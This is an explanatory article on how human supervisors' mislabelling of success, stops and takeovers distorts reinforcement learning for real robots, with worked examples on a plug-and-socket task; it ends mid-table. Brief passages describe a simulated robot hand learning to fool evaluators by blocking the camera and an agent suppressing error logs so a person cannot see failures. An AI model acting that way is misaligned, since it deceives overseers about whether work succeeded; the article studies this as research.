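# Human supervisors' errors in the training of robots and other embodied agents

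## How a person supervises a robot while it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each outcome gets a numerical score, and an algorithm shifts the machine's behaviour towards whatever scored well. A simulation can compute the score because it tracks the position of every object. With a real robot, the cameras may show a plug near a socket, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the plug is in. Practice on real hardware also breaks things, and a robot that starts out moving at random can go for hours without one success. Research groups therefore often put a supervisor beside the robot. The supervisor, also called an operator, overseer or annotator, says when an attempt has succeeded, ends attempts that look hopeless, and takes the controls when things go wrong. These judgements become training data, so a mistaken one changes what the robot learns.

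*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley. Human supervisors used it to train physical robot arms on jobs such as seating a memory card in a motherboard, threading a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On each of twelve tasks the trained robot succeeded in all 100 test trials, mostly after one to two and a half hours of practice (the timing belt took six). Much of this success depended on human help. When the group withheld both demonstrations and corrections on three of the tasks, the robots never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections during practice, they completed all of the object flips, 48% of the memory-card insertions and none of the car-dashboard assemblies.

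Researchers still use this procedure. *ReF-HIL* (2026) includes HIL-SERL as a baseline, and its experiments also begin with 20 successful demonstrations per task, followed by practice under human correction.

### The learning problem, with a plug and a socket

A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket might read its sensors and receive a new command ten times a second. The sensor reading, called the *state*, consists of camera images and the position, speed and contact forces of the hand. The command, called the *action*, is usually a small movement of the hand. Training is meant to improve the *policy*, the rule that turns states into actions, which in practice is a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, starting with the reset of the scene.

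The reward in this example is *sparse*: zero at every step until the plug is home, and one at that moment. Luo and colleagues chose sparse rewards too, because partial credit for getting closer takes long to design and has to be designed afresh for each task. (They do subtract a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping.)

A future reward counts for less than an immediate one. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99 per step, a success one second away is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a success ten seconds away is worth about 0.37. This gives the robot a reason to be quick. HIL-SERL discounts future rewards more steeply, with factors between 0.96 and 0.985 depending on the task. In the memory-card task, where γ = 0.97, a success ten seconds away is worth only about 0.05.

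The last piece is the *critic*, a second network that estimates how much discounted reward lies ahead. Write V(s) for its estimate of the reward to come if the policy carries on from state s. Training repeatedly takes a recorded step and moves the critic's estimate for that step towards a target:

target = r + γ(1 − done) V(next state)

Here r is the reward recorded for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(next state) is the critic's current estimate for the state the step led to. *Done* is 1 if the episode ended for good at that step (a termination) and 0 otherwise, including when something interrupted the episode (a truncation). When *done* is 1, the second term is zero, leaving only the recorded reward.

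If the plug goes in, r and done are both 1 on the final step, so the target is 1. On the step before, both are 0. Once the critic has learned that the following state is worth 1, the target for that step is 0.99, and the target one step earlier is 0.98. So the value of success spreads back to the start of the movement, one recorded step at a time.

HIL-SERL's critic scores a state and an action together, and the average of those scores over the actions the policy might choose serves as V. Luo and colleagues' printed formula omits the (1 − done) factor, but an episodic task needs it, because without it the critic would keep adding value from beyond the end of the attempt. A separate update then pushes the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. When the supervisor presses a button, the press sets r and, if it ends the attempt, usually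 done as well. The supervisor's label therefore reaches the policy through the critic.

### One episode in HIL-SERL

The supervisor makes some judgements before the robot's first practice episode. They drive the robot by hand with a SpaceMouse, a small controller that moves in three dimensions, and click its button when the task is complete. The system labels the camera images from those moments 1 and all the others 0. These images are used to train a success detector, a model that predicts from camera images whether the robot has completed the task. About 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples are enough, and collecting them takes about five minutes. The detector's accuracy on test images was 95% to 99%, depending on the task. The supervisor then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

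Each practice episode starts with a reset. For the memory card, a scripted motion carries the hand back and varies its starting position over a range of 4 cm. For the timing belt, a person puts everything back. The policy then sends the arm ten commands a second, for at most 100 steps on the memory card and 200 on the belt.

At any step the supervisor can take over by pushing the SpaceMouse, and the robot then follows the human's actions instead of the policy's until the supervisor lets go. One episode can contain several takeovers. Luo and colleagues describe supervisors taking over when the robot is heading into a state it cannot recover from, or is stuck in a habit that it would take a long time to escape unaided. Takeovers are frequent at the start and taper off as the policy improves. The group also warns against persistently long takeovers that carry the robot all the way to success,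 because these make the critic overestimate future rewards, especially early in training. This advice is slightly at odds with the group's description of its own training runs, in which the early takeovers were long and sparse.

In most HIL-SERL tasks, the success detector decides whether the robot has succeeded, so the supervisor's clicks affect that decision only indirectly. In the Jenga task, however, a person labelled every episode at its end. Every episode ran its full 20 steps, and the run took 10,000 steps over an hour and a quarter, so the person gave 500 labels, about one every nine seconds including resets. Luo and colleagues do not estimate how many were wrong.

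The version of HIL-SERL in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, makes the detector optional. According to Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, a supervisor at a keyboard presses "s" for success, escape for failure and the space bar to take over or hand back control. When the supervisor is recording demonstrations, the success key ends the episode with a reward of 1. The failure key and the time limit both end it with 0, so failed, timed-out and abandoned attempts all get the same reward.

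The system records each step as the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Demonstrations go into one store and the robot's own practice into another, and steps taken during a takeover go into both. The learning program runs alongside the robot, drawing half of every training batch from each store to update the critic and the policy. It periodically sends the new policy to the arm, by default every four seconds in Hugging Face's version.

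This even split gives human-controlled steps extra weight. By the end of the memory-card run, the robot had gathered 32,000 steps, while twenty demonstrations of up to 100 steps each add up to at most 2,000. With 2,000 demonstrated steps, each would appear in training roughly 16 times as often as a practice step. The ratio would be lower if takeovers had added steps to the smaller store. A wrong label on a human-controlled step gets the same extra weight, and it can keep doing harm for the rest of the run because the algorithm keeps relearning from old data. Hugging Face's tool has a button for re-recording a spoiled demonstration, but Luo and colleagues don't describe an equivalent for practice episodes.

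Early in training, successes may come almost entirely from human intervention. Kim, Saha and colleagues, in *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, ran the Hugging Face version of HIL-SERL on a low-cost arm and in simulation. They report that for most of training the policy earned no reward without human intervention. This is an informal account by a small team, with no controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the Berkeley group's failures without human help.

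### Who decides that the plug is in

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses the supervisor's label as the ground truth for ending an episode, even though a detector that is right 97% of the time might seem good enough to take over the labelling. The system keeps a pretrained robot model fixed and trains a small network to correct its movements. In its hardest task, which is close to the running example, the robot has to line up a plug with several holes and push it all the way in. The gripper hides the socket in the last stage. The paper shows a partly inserted plug from the base camera and from a person's viewpoint, and only the second picture reveals that the plug is not fully in.

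Other evidence also suggests that the cameras miss something here. The same system succeeded at the insertion 93% of the time with a force sensor added to its inputs, compared with 50% with cameras and joint readings alone. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise write that changes in viewpoint, occlusion and lighting easily disrupt the judgments of general-purpose vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. But the weakness of automatic judges doesn't show that a person judges well. Liu and colleagues assert that a human can judge the insertion accurately, but they did not count how often their supervisors, or a detector in their place, got it wrong. If a system treats the human label as ground truth, no later step in the training loop can show that the label is wrong.

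In HiL-ResRL, the supervisor can also trigger an immediate failure signal, which resets the scene, if the robot reaches a dangerous state or a deadlock that a correction cannot undo. There are good reasons to have someone step in. In an hour of practice at the insertion task, joint limits or excessive force set off 15 automatic emergency stops when the robot explored alone and 2 when a person guided it. These are single counts from a real robot, so the ratio is rough. Still, the failure signal reflects the supervisor's prediction that the attempt would fail, and the data record that prediction as a failure.

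Even when everyone agrees that a task succeeded, the moment of success can be unclear. Zhai and colleagues trained their own automatic judge on recordings of successful attempts. They labeled the first 80% of each recording as unfinished and the last 5% as finished, and left the part in between unlabeled because the exact point of completion was too hard to pinpoint. In a ten-second attempt, the unlabeled part lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 control steps, and a supervisor with a success button has to pick one of those steps.

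### The kinds of error

In the plug example (ten steps a second, a reward of 1 on success, γ = 0.99), suppose that the supervisor labels by hand and that either button ends the episode for good. Supervision can then go wrong in these ways:

| Error | What happens at the socket | What the data then contain |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The plug rests crooked on the rim and the supervisor presses "success" | A reward of 1 for a plug that is not in |
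| False failure | The plug is home but the gripper hides it, and the supervisor presses "failure" | A reward of 0 and a final end, at the very state the robot should seek |
| Success called too early | The press comes half a second before the plug seats | The reward five steps ahead of the event, and no record of the last push |
| Success called too late | The press comes half a second after the plug seats | Five extra steps without reward, during which the plug was already in |
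| Premature stop | The plug scrapes along the edge and the supervisor gives up after four seconds | An ending with no reward, though the outcome was still open |
| Mistimed takeover | The supervisor grabs control from a robot that was about to recover, or waits until the plug has jammed | Human actions in place of a recovery, or a long run of bad steps before the correction |

The rows overlap. If a supervisor calls success too early and ends the episode, that is also a premature stop, in this case made out of hope. If the plug would never have seated, it is a false success too. A supervisor's working habits can also blur the difference between a failure and an abandoned attempt. Kim and colleagues, who gave rewards from the keyboard, settled on letting the policy run without interference and giving it zero reward when it did something random. They took over only to steer it to a success.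 If giving zero reward also ended the attempt, they were judging how the movement looked before anyone knew how the attempt would turn out.

Anyone who reviews a clear video of the socket can catch a false success or a late press. A premature stop is harder to establish, because the video can't show what the robot would have done in the remaining six seconds. It is also hard to show that an early takeover was unnecessary, because someone would have to put the robot back in the same state and let it continue alone.

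## Why supervisors misjudge what the robot has done

A supervisor can mislabel what a robot has done because of a poor view of the scene, expectations of the robot, an unclear standard of success, personal habits of judgement or fatigue. Researchers have run experiments with real people on expectations, standards and personal habits. The evidence for poor views consists of a well-documented incident and a theory, while the claim about fatigue is mostly asserted without evidence.

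### What the camera hides

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training a machine from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A model learns a reward function that would explain these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the machine on that reward. The person then compares further pairs of clips, mostly ones where the reward model is least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

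In another task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. A flat image gives few clues to depth, so a hand well short of an object can look much like a hand closed around it. OpenAI solved the problem in that task by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The evaluators were real people, but OpenAI does not report how many comparisons they got wrong.

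Training makes a bad camera angle mislead supervisors more often. A robot that isn't learning might produce a misleading picture once in a hundred attempts. A learning algorithm makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, so the misleading picture can become its usual result. This can happen even if the policy doesn't represent the camera or the evaluator. The plug task has the same weakness because its socket is hidden.

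*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models the problem mathematically, distinguishing the sequence of states s (what happened) from the sequence of observations o (what the person saw). The person's belief B(s | o) is the probability they give to each history s after seeing o. The paper assumes that people give weight only to histories that would have produced exactly what they saw, but there are often several. In one constructed example, a software agent installs drivers and the person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so an error may have occurred even if the log is empty. How strongly the person suspects this depends on what they already thought about the agent, and may differ between a wholly empty log and one that goes blank after a successful installation.

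The same reasoning applies to the plug. Suppose the final camera image looks identical whether the plug is seated or resting on the rim, and the supervisor correctly believes that 80% of such attempts succeed. The image adds no information, so "success" is the best guess every time, and one in five attempts becomes a false success. Early in training, when perhaps 30% succeed, the best guess is "failure" every time, and 30% become false failures. If q is the true share of successes, even a supervisor who knows q will mislabel a share of at least min(q, 1 − q). This minimum peaks at one half, when the robot succeeds half the time. A second camera might reduce it, but paying closer attention to the same image won't.

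Supervisors make more errors when their expectations are out of date. If the robot now succeeds 60% of the time but the supervisor still thinks it succeeds 40% of the time, they will press "failure" on every ambiguous image and be wrong about 60% of them.

### What the supervisor expects of the robot

Supervisors also act on their expectations before the robot has done anything. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had college students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The supervisor could let the robot try, or interrupt before the attempt and fetch the object with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts at easy objects and 75% at hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path. The analysis covers 33 people, each with 71 trials.

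Supervisors interrupted about 18% of the hard attempts the robot was about to make alone, and under 1% of the easy ones. A success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing. The robot had a 75% chance of succeeding with a hard object, so letting it try was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Supervisors typically gave up those points when they interrupted.

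Mangalindan and colleagues explain the interruptions with a statistical model in which trust is a hidden state, either high or low. On hard objects, the estimated probability of letting the robot try was 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust with probability 0.71. Later successes on easy objects did not restore high trust, but a success on a hard object did with probability 0.64. The low-trust estimates have wide margins of error because low trust was rare. The explanation is also somewhat circular, since the model infers trust partly from the interruptions it is meant to explain. However, its estimates of trust rose with the trust that participants reported on an 11-point scale.

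If this pattern holds, low trust can sustain itself. A supervisor who interrupts the hard attempts prevents the successes that would have changed their mind. If the training system also records interruptions as failures, its data will seem to confirm the distrust. The group also tested a remedy on 18 other people. The robot asked for help with hard objects when the model estimated that trust was low, and otherwise tried alone. The median score was 84, compared with 69 when the robot never asked for help.

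*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both needless and missing interventions in a physical experiment. Each of the 60 participants watched a robot arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could push the arm towards a different target at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. The robot's planned movements would have succeeded 25% of the time for half the participants and 75% of the time for the other half. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes.

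Wang and colleagues report that people supervising the weak robot failed to correct 11.3% of its planned failures, compared with 2.8% for the strong robot. The supervisors needlessly corrected 2.0% of the weak robot's planned successes and 9.8% of the strong robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that when people are unsure, they assume a weak robot will succeed, but correct a strong one as soon as it seems to be going wrong.

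However, the published numbers are inconsistent. In 64 trials, the weak robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected. Roughly a quarter of the uncorrected trials should then have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the strong robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. Swapping the labels of the two groups would give 3.7% and 8.5%, much closer to the reported 4.1% and 7.1%. The results would then also match the original prediction that people overlook more failures by a robot they trust.

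A swap is only a guess at what went wrong. The data do show that the robot's record changed real people's error rates by a factor of four or five, but the direction of the change remains doubtful. The experiment also varied how easily an observer could tell where the arm was heading. In the *legible* condition, the arm exaggerated its path so that its target became obvious sooner. This made no significant difference to either kind of error, although with ten people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

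Both experiments asked people to predict a failure, which matters for deciding when to stop a robot or take over from it. People give a success label after the event, so their expectations may distort it less if they have a clear view. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested judgements of completed behaviour, though they asked for preferences rather than success labels. They hypothesise that people judge an action partly by what they imagine the machine would do next. For example, a short route along a cliff looks good if the driver is perfect, but a clumsy driver should take the long way round.

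The researchers first showed one group of online participants a car driving well and a second group a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All three groups then watched pairs of driving-simulator videos in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

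This shows that expectations can shift a judgement, but not that they make it wrong, because a choice between two legal drives has no correct answer, unlike the question of whether a plug is in. The evidence that mistaken beliefs harm learning comes from theory and simulation. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an error of size δ in the labeller's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained policy's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that is 100δ, so the guarantee is loose.

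They also used artificial preferences to train a simulated agent to cross a grid with dangerous squares. When the agent could act without error, preferences based on an accurate belief about its abilities led to an average return of 7.92, while those based on the belief that half its moves were random led to 3.47. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, the mistaken belief that it was flawless produced a better result than the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47).

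### Unclear standards of success

Even a supervisor with a perfect view and no preconceptions needs a rule for judging what the robot did. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues studied how people score failures when the facts are plain. They had 36 people watch a real robot play the card game Set. Three cards form a set if, on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill), they are either all alike or all different. Each board had twelve cards and exactly one set. Participants tried the board themselves and saw the solution before watching the robot pick three cards. A ring or a buzzer indicated whether the pick was right, and participants scored each pick from 1 to 10. The experimenters had scripted the picks, so everyone scored the same mistakes.

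People agreed almost completely about successes, which averaged 9.87. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. To find out why the scores varied, the group fitted a linear formula to each person's scores, using the number of chosen cards that belonged to the solution and the number of features on which the choice obeyed the rules. Nine people gave significant weight only to the solution cards, seven only to the rules, and 20 to both. Their explanations in interviews matched the formulas.

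Training needed far more scores than people could give, so Georgiou and colleagues used simulated scores to measure the effect on learning. They applied each person's formula to picks on 10 million smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average. The best network found it every time, and the worst found it 3.2% of the time, barely above the 1.8% expected from random guessing.

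This spread is surprising, because only the correct cards get full marks on both inputs, so any formula that gives positive credit for either input ranks them highest. Some networks still failed to learn the right answer, even though the labels identified it. Consistent, sensible feedback may not be enough if the learning algorithm works poorly with the way a person divides partial credit.

A sparse reward avoids this problem because it gives no partial credit. In the card game, a buzzer had already signalled the outcome, so the near-perfect agreement on successes is only limited encouragement for anyone who relies on a success button. When a plug sits a millimetre out of its socket, the supervisor has to decide whether that counts as a success. People who weigh near misses differently will probably decide such cases differently, although the card game didn't test this.

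People also find fault with successes. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), 62 people taught a robot arm online by commenting on six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of the arm preparing a salad. In two of the videos, the robot added an ingredient correctly. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor), participants gave the tomato video an average of 1.27 and the lettuce video 1.84. One participant thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted it to pour into the exact centre of the bowl. Neither complaint was about whether the food had reached the bowl, so a supervisor who pressed the failure button to express one would create a false failure.

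Huang and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to see how a robot's errors change the way people teach it. The other four videos showed the arm missing a cup, pouring from an empty one, spilling onions and adding dishwasher pods to the salad. One group of 32 people had to choose between giving a good/bad rating and giving an instruction such as "move left" or "close gripper". They tended to rate the successes and give instructions after the errors. After errors, they also tied their feedback to shorter stretches of video and took longer to give it. A second group of 30 people, who typed free comments, wrote more about the errors but did not take significantly longer.

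These changes in teaching style don't measure teachers' mistakes, but they could still mislead a system that counts only good/bad ratings, because it would miss the many reactions to failure that were given as instructions. The error with the dishwasher pods drew more "bad" ratings than the other errors. One participant explained that the robot seemed to lack a concept, which movement commands could not teach. Free comments could also mislead a system that treated encouragement as a success label, because it would record a success when the teacher knew the attempt had failed. After the robot missed the tomatoes, one person wrote "you'll get it next time", and another praised everything the robot did after it left the cup behind.

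### Differences between people

If some people judge robots better than others, a laboratory could choose the better judges as its supervisors. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that might identify them. They recruited 46 people in the atrium of a university building, gave them a questionnaire and showed them a simulated robot assembling a nut and preparing coffee. Each person watched three attempts at each task, by policies with different amounts of training. The robot paused after every 30 actions so that the person could rate it on a five-point scale from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. The study collected 4,655 ratings.

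Fang and colleagues sorted the ratings into negative, neutral and positive and compared them with a reward model derived from expert demonstrations. The two agreed 51.8% of the time on average, and 74.5% for the best participant. However, the reward model could give a low score to a sound movement that differed from the experts' movements. Participants were also judging short fragments of a long task, often before anything had succeeded or failed. The 51.8% therefore doesn't tell us how often a supervisor would label a finished episode correctly.

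Experience with robots had a correlation of 0.25 with agreement, and educational background had one of 0.16. Fang and colleagues call these correlations notable, but with only 46 people, even the larger one is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the card-game experiment, familiarity with machine learning, with AI in general or with the game itself also made no significant difference to how well a person's scoring formula trained a network. Neither study gives strong reason to expect experts to be better teachers.

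Fang and colleagues also trained a model to predict people's ratings. With only the computed reward as input, it predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 32.6% of the time. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 55.8%, and raised accuracy on a simpler positive/negative scale from 79.4% to 87.0%. The improvement shows that ratings depend on who gives them, but it is weaker evidence that the measured traits are the reason. The researchers split the ratings into training and test data at random, so ratings from the same person could appear in both. Because detailed questionnaire answers can identify a person, the model may have learned the rating habits of the 46 participants without learning anything that applies to other people.

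The robot-arm experiment suggests that supervisors can differ widely even within one experimental condition. In the group with the most needless corrections, the average rate was 9.8% and the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. Since a rate cannot fall below zero, some participants must have intervened far more than average while many rarely did. A laboratory that trains a robot with one supervisor could get someone from either end of that range and would be unable to tell which from the data.

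### Fatigue and inattention

Xue, An and Yan write in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that human supervisors may tire as training goes on and fail to notice danger. They also mention carelessness, unfamiliar controls and network delays. In a driving example, a model that had learned from human interventions called for help at a safe moment. Xue and colleagues think overcautious people are the likely reason, but the model may instead have made an error in imitating them. The paper uses these claims about human error as premises for its design, in which a separate program decides when to ask for human control so that nobody has to watch constantly.

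Some indirect evidence comes from excluded data. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded 6 of the 39 people in their first experiment because they were inattentive, kept checking their phones or could not follow basic instructions, and 2 of the 20 in their second for the same reasons. That is about one person in seven, in paid sessions with an experimenter present, which lasted about an hour in the first experiment. The exclusions don't show whether these people were bored or confused, or when in the session their attention failed. Because they were excluded, the published interruption rates describe attentive people, so a less closely watched supervisor might do worse.

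Dandekar and colleagues discarded even more, keeping only the 146 of 259 online participants who passed the quality checks. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer normal driving over driving through a red light or into a guardrail, and also report extreme confidence in those answers. An attentive participant who reported less confidence could fail, so the number of exclusions doesn't measure inattention either.

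In the one comparison over time, Wang and colleagues found that participants missed more necessary corrections in the first half of their 64 trials than in the second (p = 0.0095), the opposite of what fatigue would be expected to produce. Participants may have been learning what the robot's failures looked like, which could have hidden any effect of fatigue. The result may not hold for a full training run, which can last for hours. A test for fatigue would need an independent record of the outcomes over a session that long, and would compare the supervisor's error rate at the start with the rate at the end. The robot's changing success rate would complicate even that comparison, because ambiguous attempts may be more common at some stages of training than at others.

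## What wrong success labels do to learning

The harm from a supervisor's wrong labels depends on how many there are, how often the robot succeeds, and whether the mistakes are random or cluster around particular situations.

### How many recorded successes are real

Suppose the robot achieves the task in a share p of its episodes. The supervisor labels some of these real successes as failures, and FN (the false-failure rate) is the share they get wrong. They also label a share FP (the false-success rate) of the real failures as successes. The labelled success rate is then

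p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

The first term counts the real successes that the supervisor recognised. The second counts the failures that passed as successes.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a supervisor labels 5% of failures as successes and 10% of successes as failures. When the robot succeeds in 10% of episodes, 100 episodes contain 10 successes and 90 failures. The supervisor recognises 9 of the successes and mislabels an average of 4.5 of the failures as successes, so a third of the 13.5 success labels are false. Once the robot succeeds in 90% of episodes, the same supervisor labels 81.5 episodes in 100 as successes, and only about 0.6% of those labels are false.

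| True success rate | Labelled successes per 100 episodes | Share of these that are false | Labelled failures per 100 episodes | Share of these that are really successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85 | 85% | 94.15 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 33% | 86.5 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5.3% | 52.5 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 81.5 | 0.6% | 18.5 | 49% |

The supervisor is equally careful in every row. False successes do most harm early in training because real successes are still rare. With a sparse reward, only a labelled success gives the critic a reward above zero, so a handful of labels can shape what the robot learns. In the first 50 episodes at a 10% success rate, this supervisor would record about seven successes, two of them false. An early false failure does less harm. The robot loses a real success and learns more slowly, but the label doesn't reinforce a wrong outcome. Late in training, almost half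 of the labelled failures are really successes, but by then the robot has plenty of correctly labelled successes.

The effect of false successes also depends on the algorithm. Some methods discard the failures and imitate only the labelled successes, so a third of what they imitate early on would be failed attempts. A critic also learns from the failures. If every failed attempt ended with the plug on the same part of the rim, the critic's data for that ending would contain 4.5 ones and 85.5 zeros, and it would rightly give the ending a low value, about 0.05. But a robot that moves almost at random leaves the plug somewhere different each time, so a false success may have no similar failures to offset it.

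Correctly labelled demonstrations reduce the share of false successes. If the robot starts with 20 of them, false successes make up about 8% of all labelled successes after those first 50 episodes, instead of a third. HIL-SERL also gives demonstrations extra weight, which further reduces the influence of false successes.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose now that the supervisor's errors depend only on whether the episode really succeeded, and on nothing else about the scene. A real success then earns an average label of 1 − FN, and a real failure earns FP. Rearranging the formula above gives the average label for a behaviour that succeeds with probability p:

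FP + (1 − FN − FP)p

With the rates in the example, the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.85p, so it ranges from 0.05 to 0.90 instead of from 0 to 1. A behaviour that succeeds more often still scores higher. One that works 60% of the time has an average label of 0.56, and one that works 50% of the time has an average of 0.475. This order holds as long as FN and FP add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and if they add up to more than 1, the worse behaviour scores higher.

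*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses the same idea. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained software to play video games from comparisons of short clips, and they count a learned reward as perfectly aligned with the true one if the two differ only by a shift and a rescaling.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, used a simulated teacher to test how often feedback can be wrong before learning fails. The teacher marked each action of a simulated robot as right or wrong while the robot tried to sort objects or find its way through a maze. The robot learned both tasks when the feedback was wrong less than half the time, and failed once the error rate reached one half, as the formula predicts.

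A lower limit, an error rate of 0.3, comes from the same study but applies to instructions. The teacher could also use gestures to tell the robot what to do next, and the robot had to work out what they meant. In the maze, 99% of training runs finished within 39 steps when every instruction was correct, 253 when 30% were wrong and 1,756 when half were wrong, compared with 393 without instructions. In the sorting task, the figure was slightly worse with 30% of instructions wrong than with no instructions (568 steps against 503), although the instructions still helped in 97% of the runs.

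Success labels are more like the right/wrong feedback than like the gestures, so the 0.3 threshold does not apply to them. Even the higher limit of one half comes from easy conditions. The tasks had few distinct states, feedback came after every action, and the simulated errors were independent.

### Too few episodes, and episodes of different lengths

The formula describes averages, but a robot may have only a few hundred episodes to learn from. Random errors shrink the gap between two behaviours, so it takes more episodes to tell which is better. The number required grows with the variance of the labels and falls with the square of the gap. To compare behaviours that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the supervisor in the example would need about 40% more episodes than one who made no mistakes. For success rates of 10% and 2%, the supervisor would need about 2.3 times as many. Random noise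 therefore also does the most harm at the start of training, when real successes are rare.

Longer episodes also make it more likely that a failure will be labeled a success. Suppose an automatic judge or a supervisor checks every step for success, with a false-success rate of 0.1% per step. The chance of at least one false success is 9.5% in a failed episode of 100 steps and 18% in one of 200 steps. Even though the errors are random at each step, a robot that takes longer has more chances to receive an undeserved reward.

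A single label at the end of each episode avoids this, but discounting can then favour quick failures. Suppose again that a robot acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 per step. One behaviour always drops the plug out of reach after two seconds, while another succeeds 5% of the time after ten seconds. With perfect labels, the slower behaviour is better because the quick one is never rewarded. With the example's error rates, the quick failure is labelled a success 5% of the time, giving an average discounted reward of about 0.041. The slower behaviour is labelled a success 9.25% of the time, but its average discounted reward is only 0.034. The errors reverse the ranking even though they depend only on the true outcome.

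The simple result is safer to rely on when every episode has the same length, as in HIL-SERL's Jenga task, where the person gave one label after 20 steps. The discount is then the same for every behaviour, so it cannot change how the behaviours rank.

### Errors that depend on the situation

Labelling errors that depend on what the robot has done can make a wrong behaviour score best, even with unlimited data. Suppose a plug resting on the rim under the gripper looks seated, and the supervisor labels it a success 70% of the time. Leaving the plug there never achieves the task, but its average label is 0.70. Suppose also that when the robot tries to insert the plug, the supervisor labels 90% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones as successes. If the robot succeeds with probability p, its average label is 0.05 + 0.85p, so it would have to succeed more than 76% of the time to score above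 0.70. A robot that currently succeeds 30% of the time has an average label of 0.305, so learning pushes it towards leaving the plug on the rim.

In this example, the robot would eventually learn to favour real insertion if it kept practising it. That might not happen if the gripper also hides real insertions from the supervisor. If the supervisor misses 40% of them, even a perfect insertion has an average label of only 0.60, and resting the plug on the rim still scores higher. Extra episodes then only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong behaviour. Real evaluators can produce this kind of reward, as they did when OpenAI's simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object.

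In another case from the Atari experiments, the human raters were contractors who compared clips about 1.7 seconds long. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball sometimes led to more reward because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, they penalised the character's deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the software learned to be passive. Ibarz and colleagues had only one training run per setting with human labels, so the scores are uncertain, but the explanation matches the learned rewards. The raters saw what happened but consistently rewarded something slightly different from the game score, which can harm learning as much as a bad camera angle.

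### Experiments with corrupted labels

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the cleanest recent test of random errors, uses machine-made labels. It trains robot policies on a mixture of demonstrations and practice. A critic rates sequences of 20 actions from the practice episodes, and the system marks the top 30% for each task as positive and the rest as negative. The policy learns from both kinds, with the mark as an extra input. At test time it always gets the positive mark, which is meant to make it act as it did in the sequences rated highest.

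The group flipped 10% or 20% of the marks at random and, in a separate test, shuffled all of them while keeping the proportion of positives the same. The second column of the table is calculated from these proportions, assuming that the critic's original marks are correct. The success rates come from two simulated benchmarks and are averages over five training runs.

| Marks used in training | Positive marks that are wrong | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RoboTwin Random |
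|---|---|---|---|
| As the critic gave them | 0% | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 21% | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 37% | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| All shuffled | 70% | 81.7% | 39.6% |

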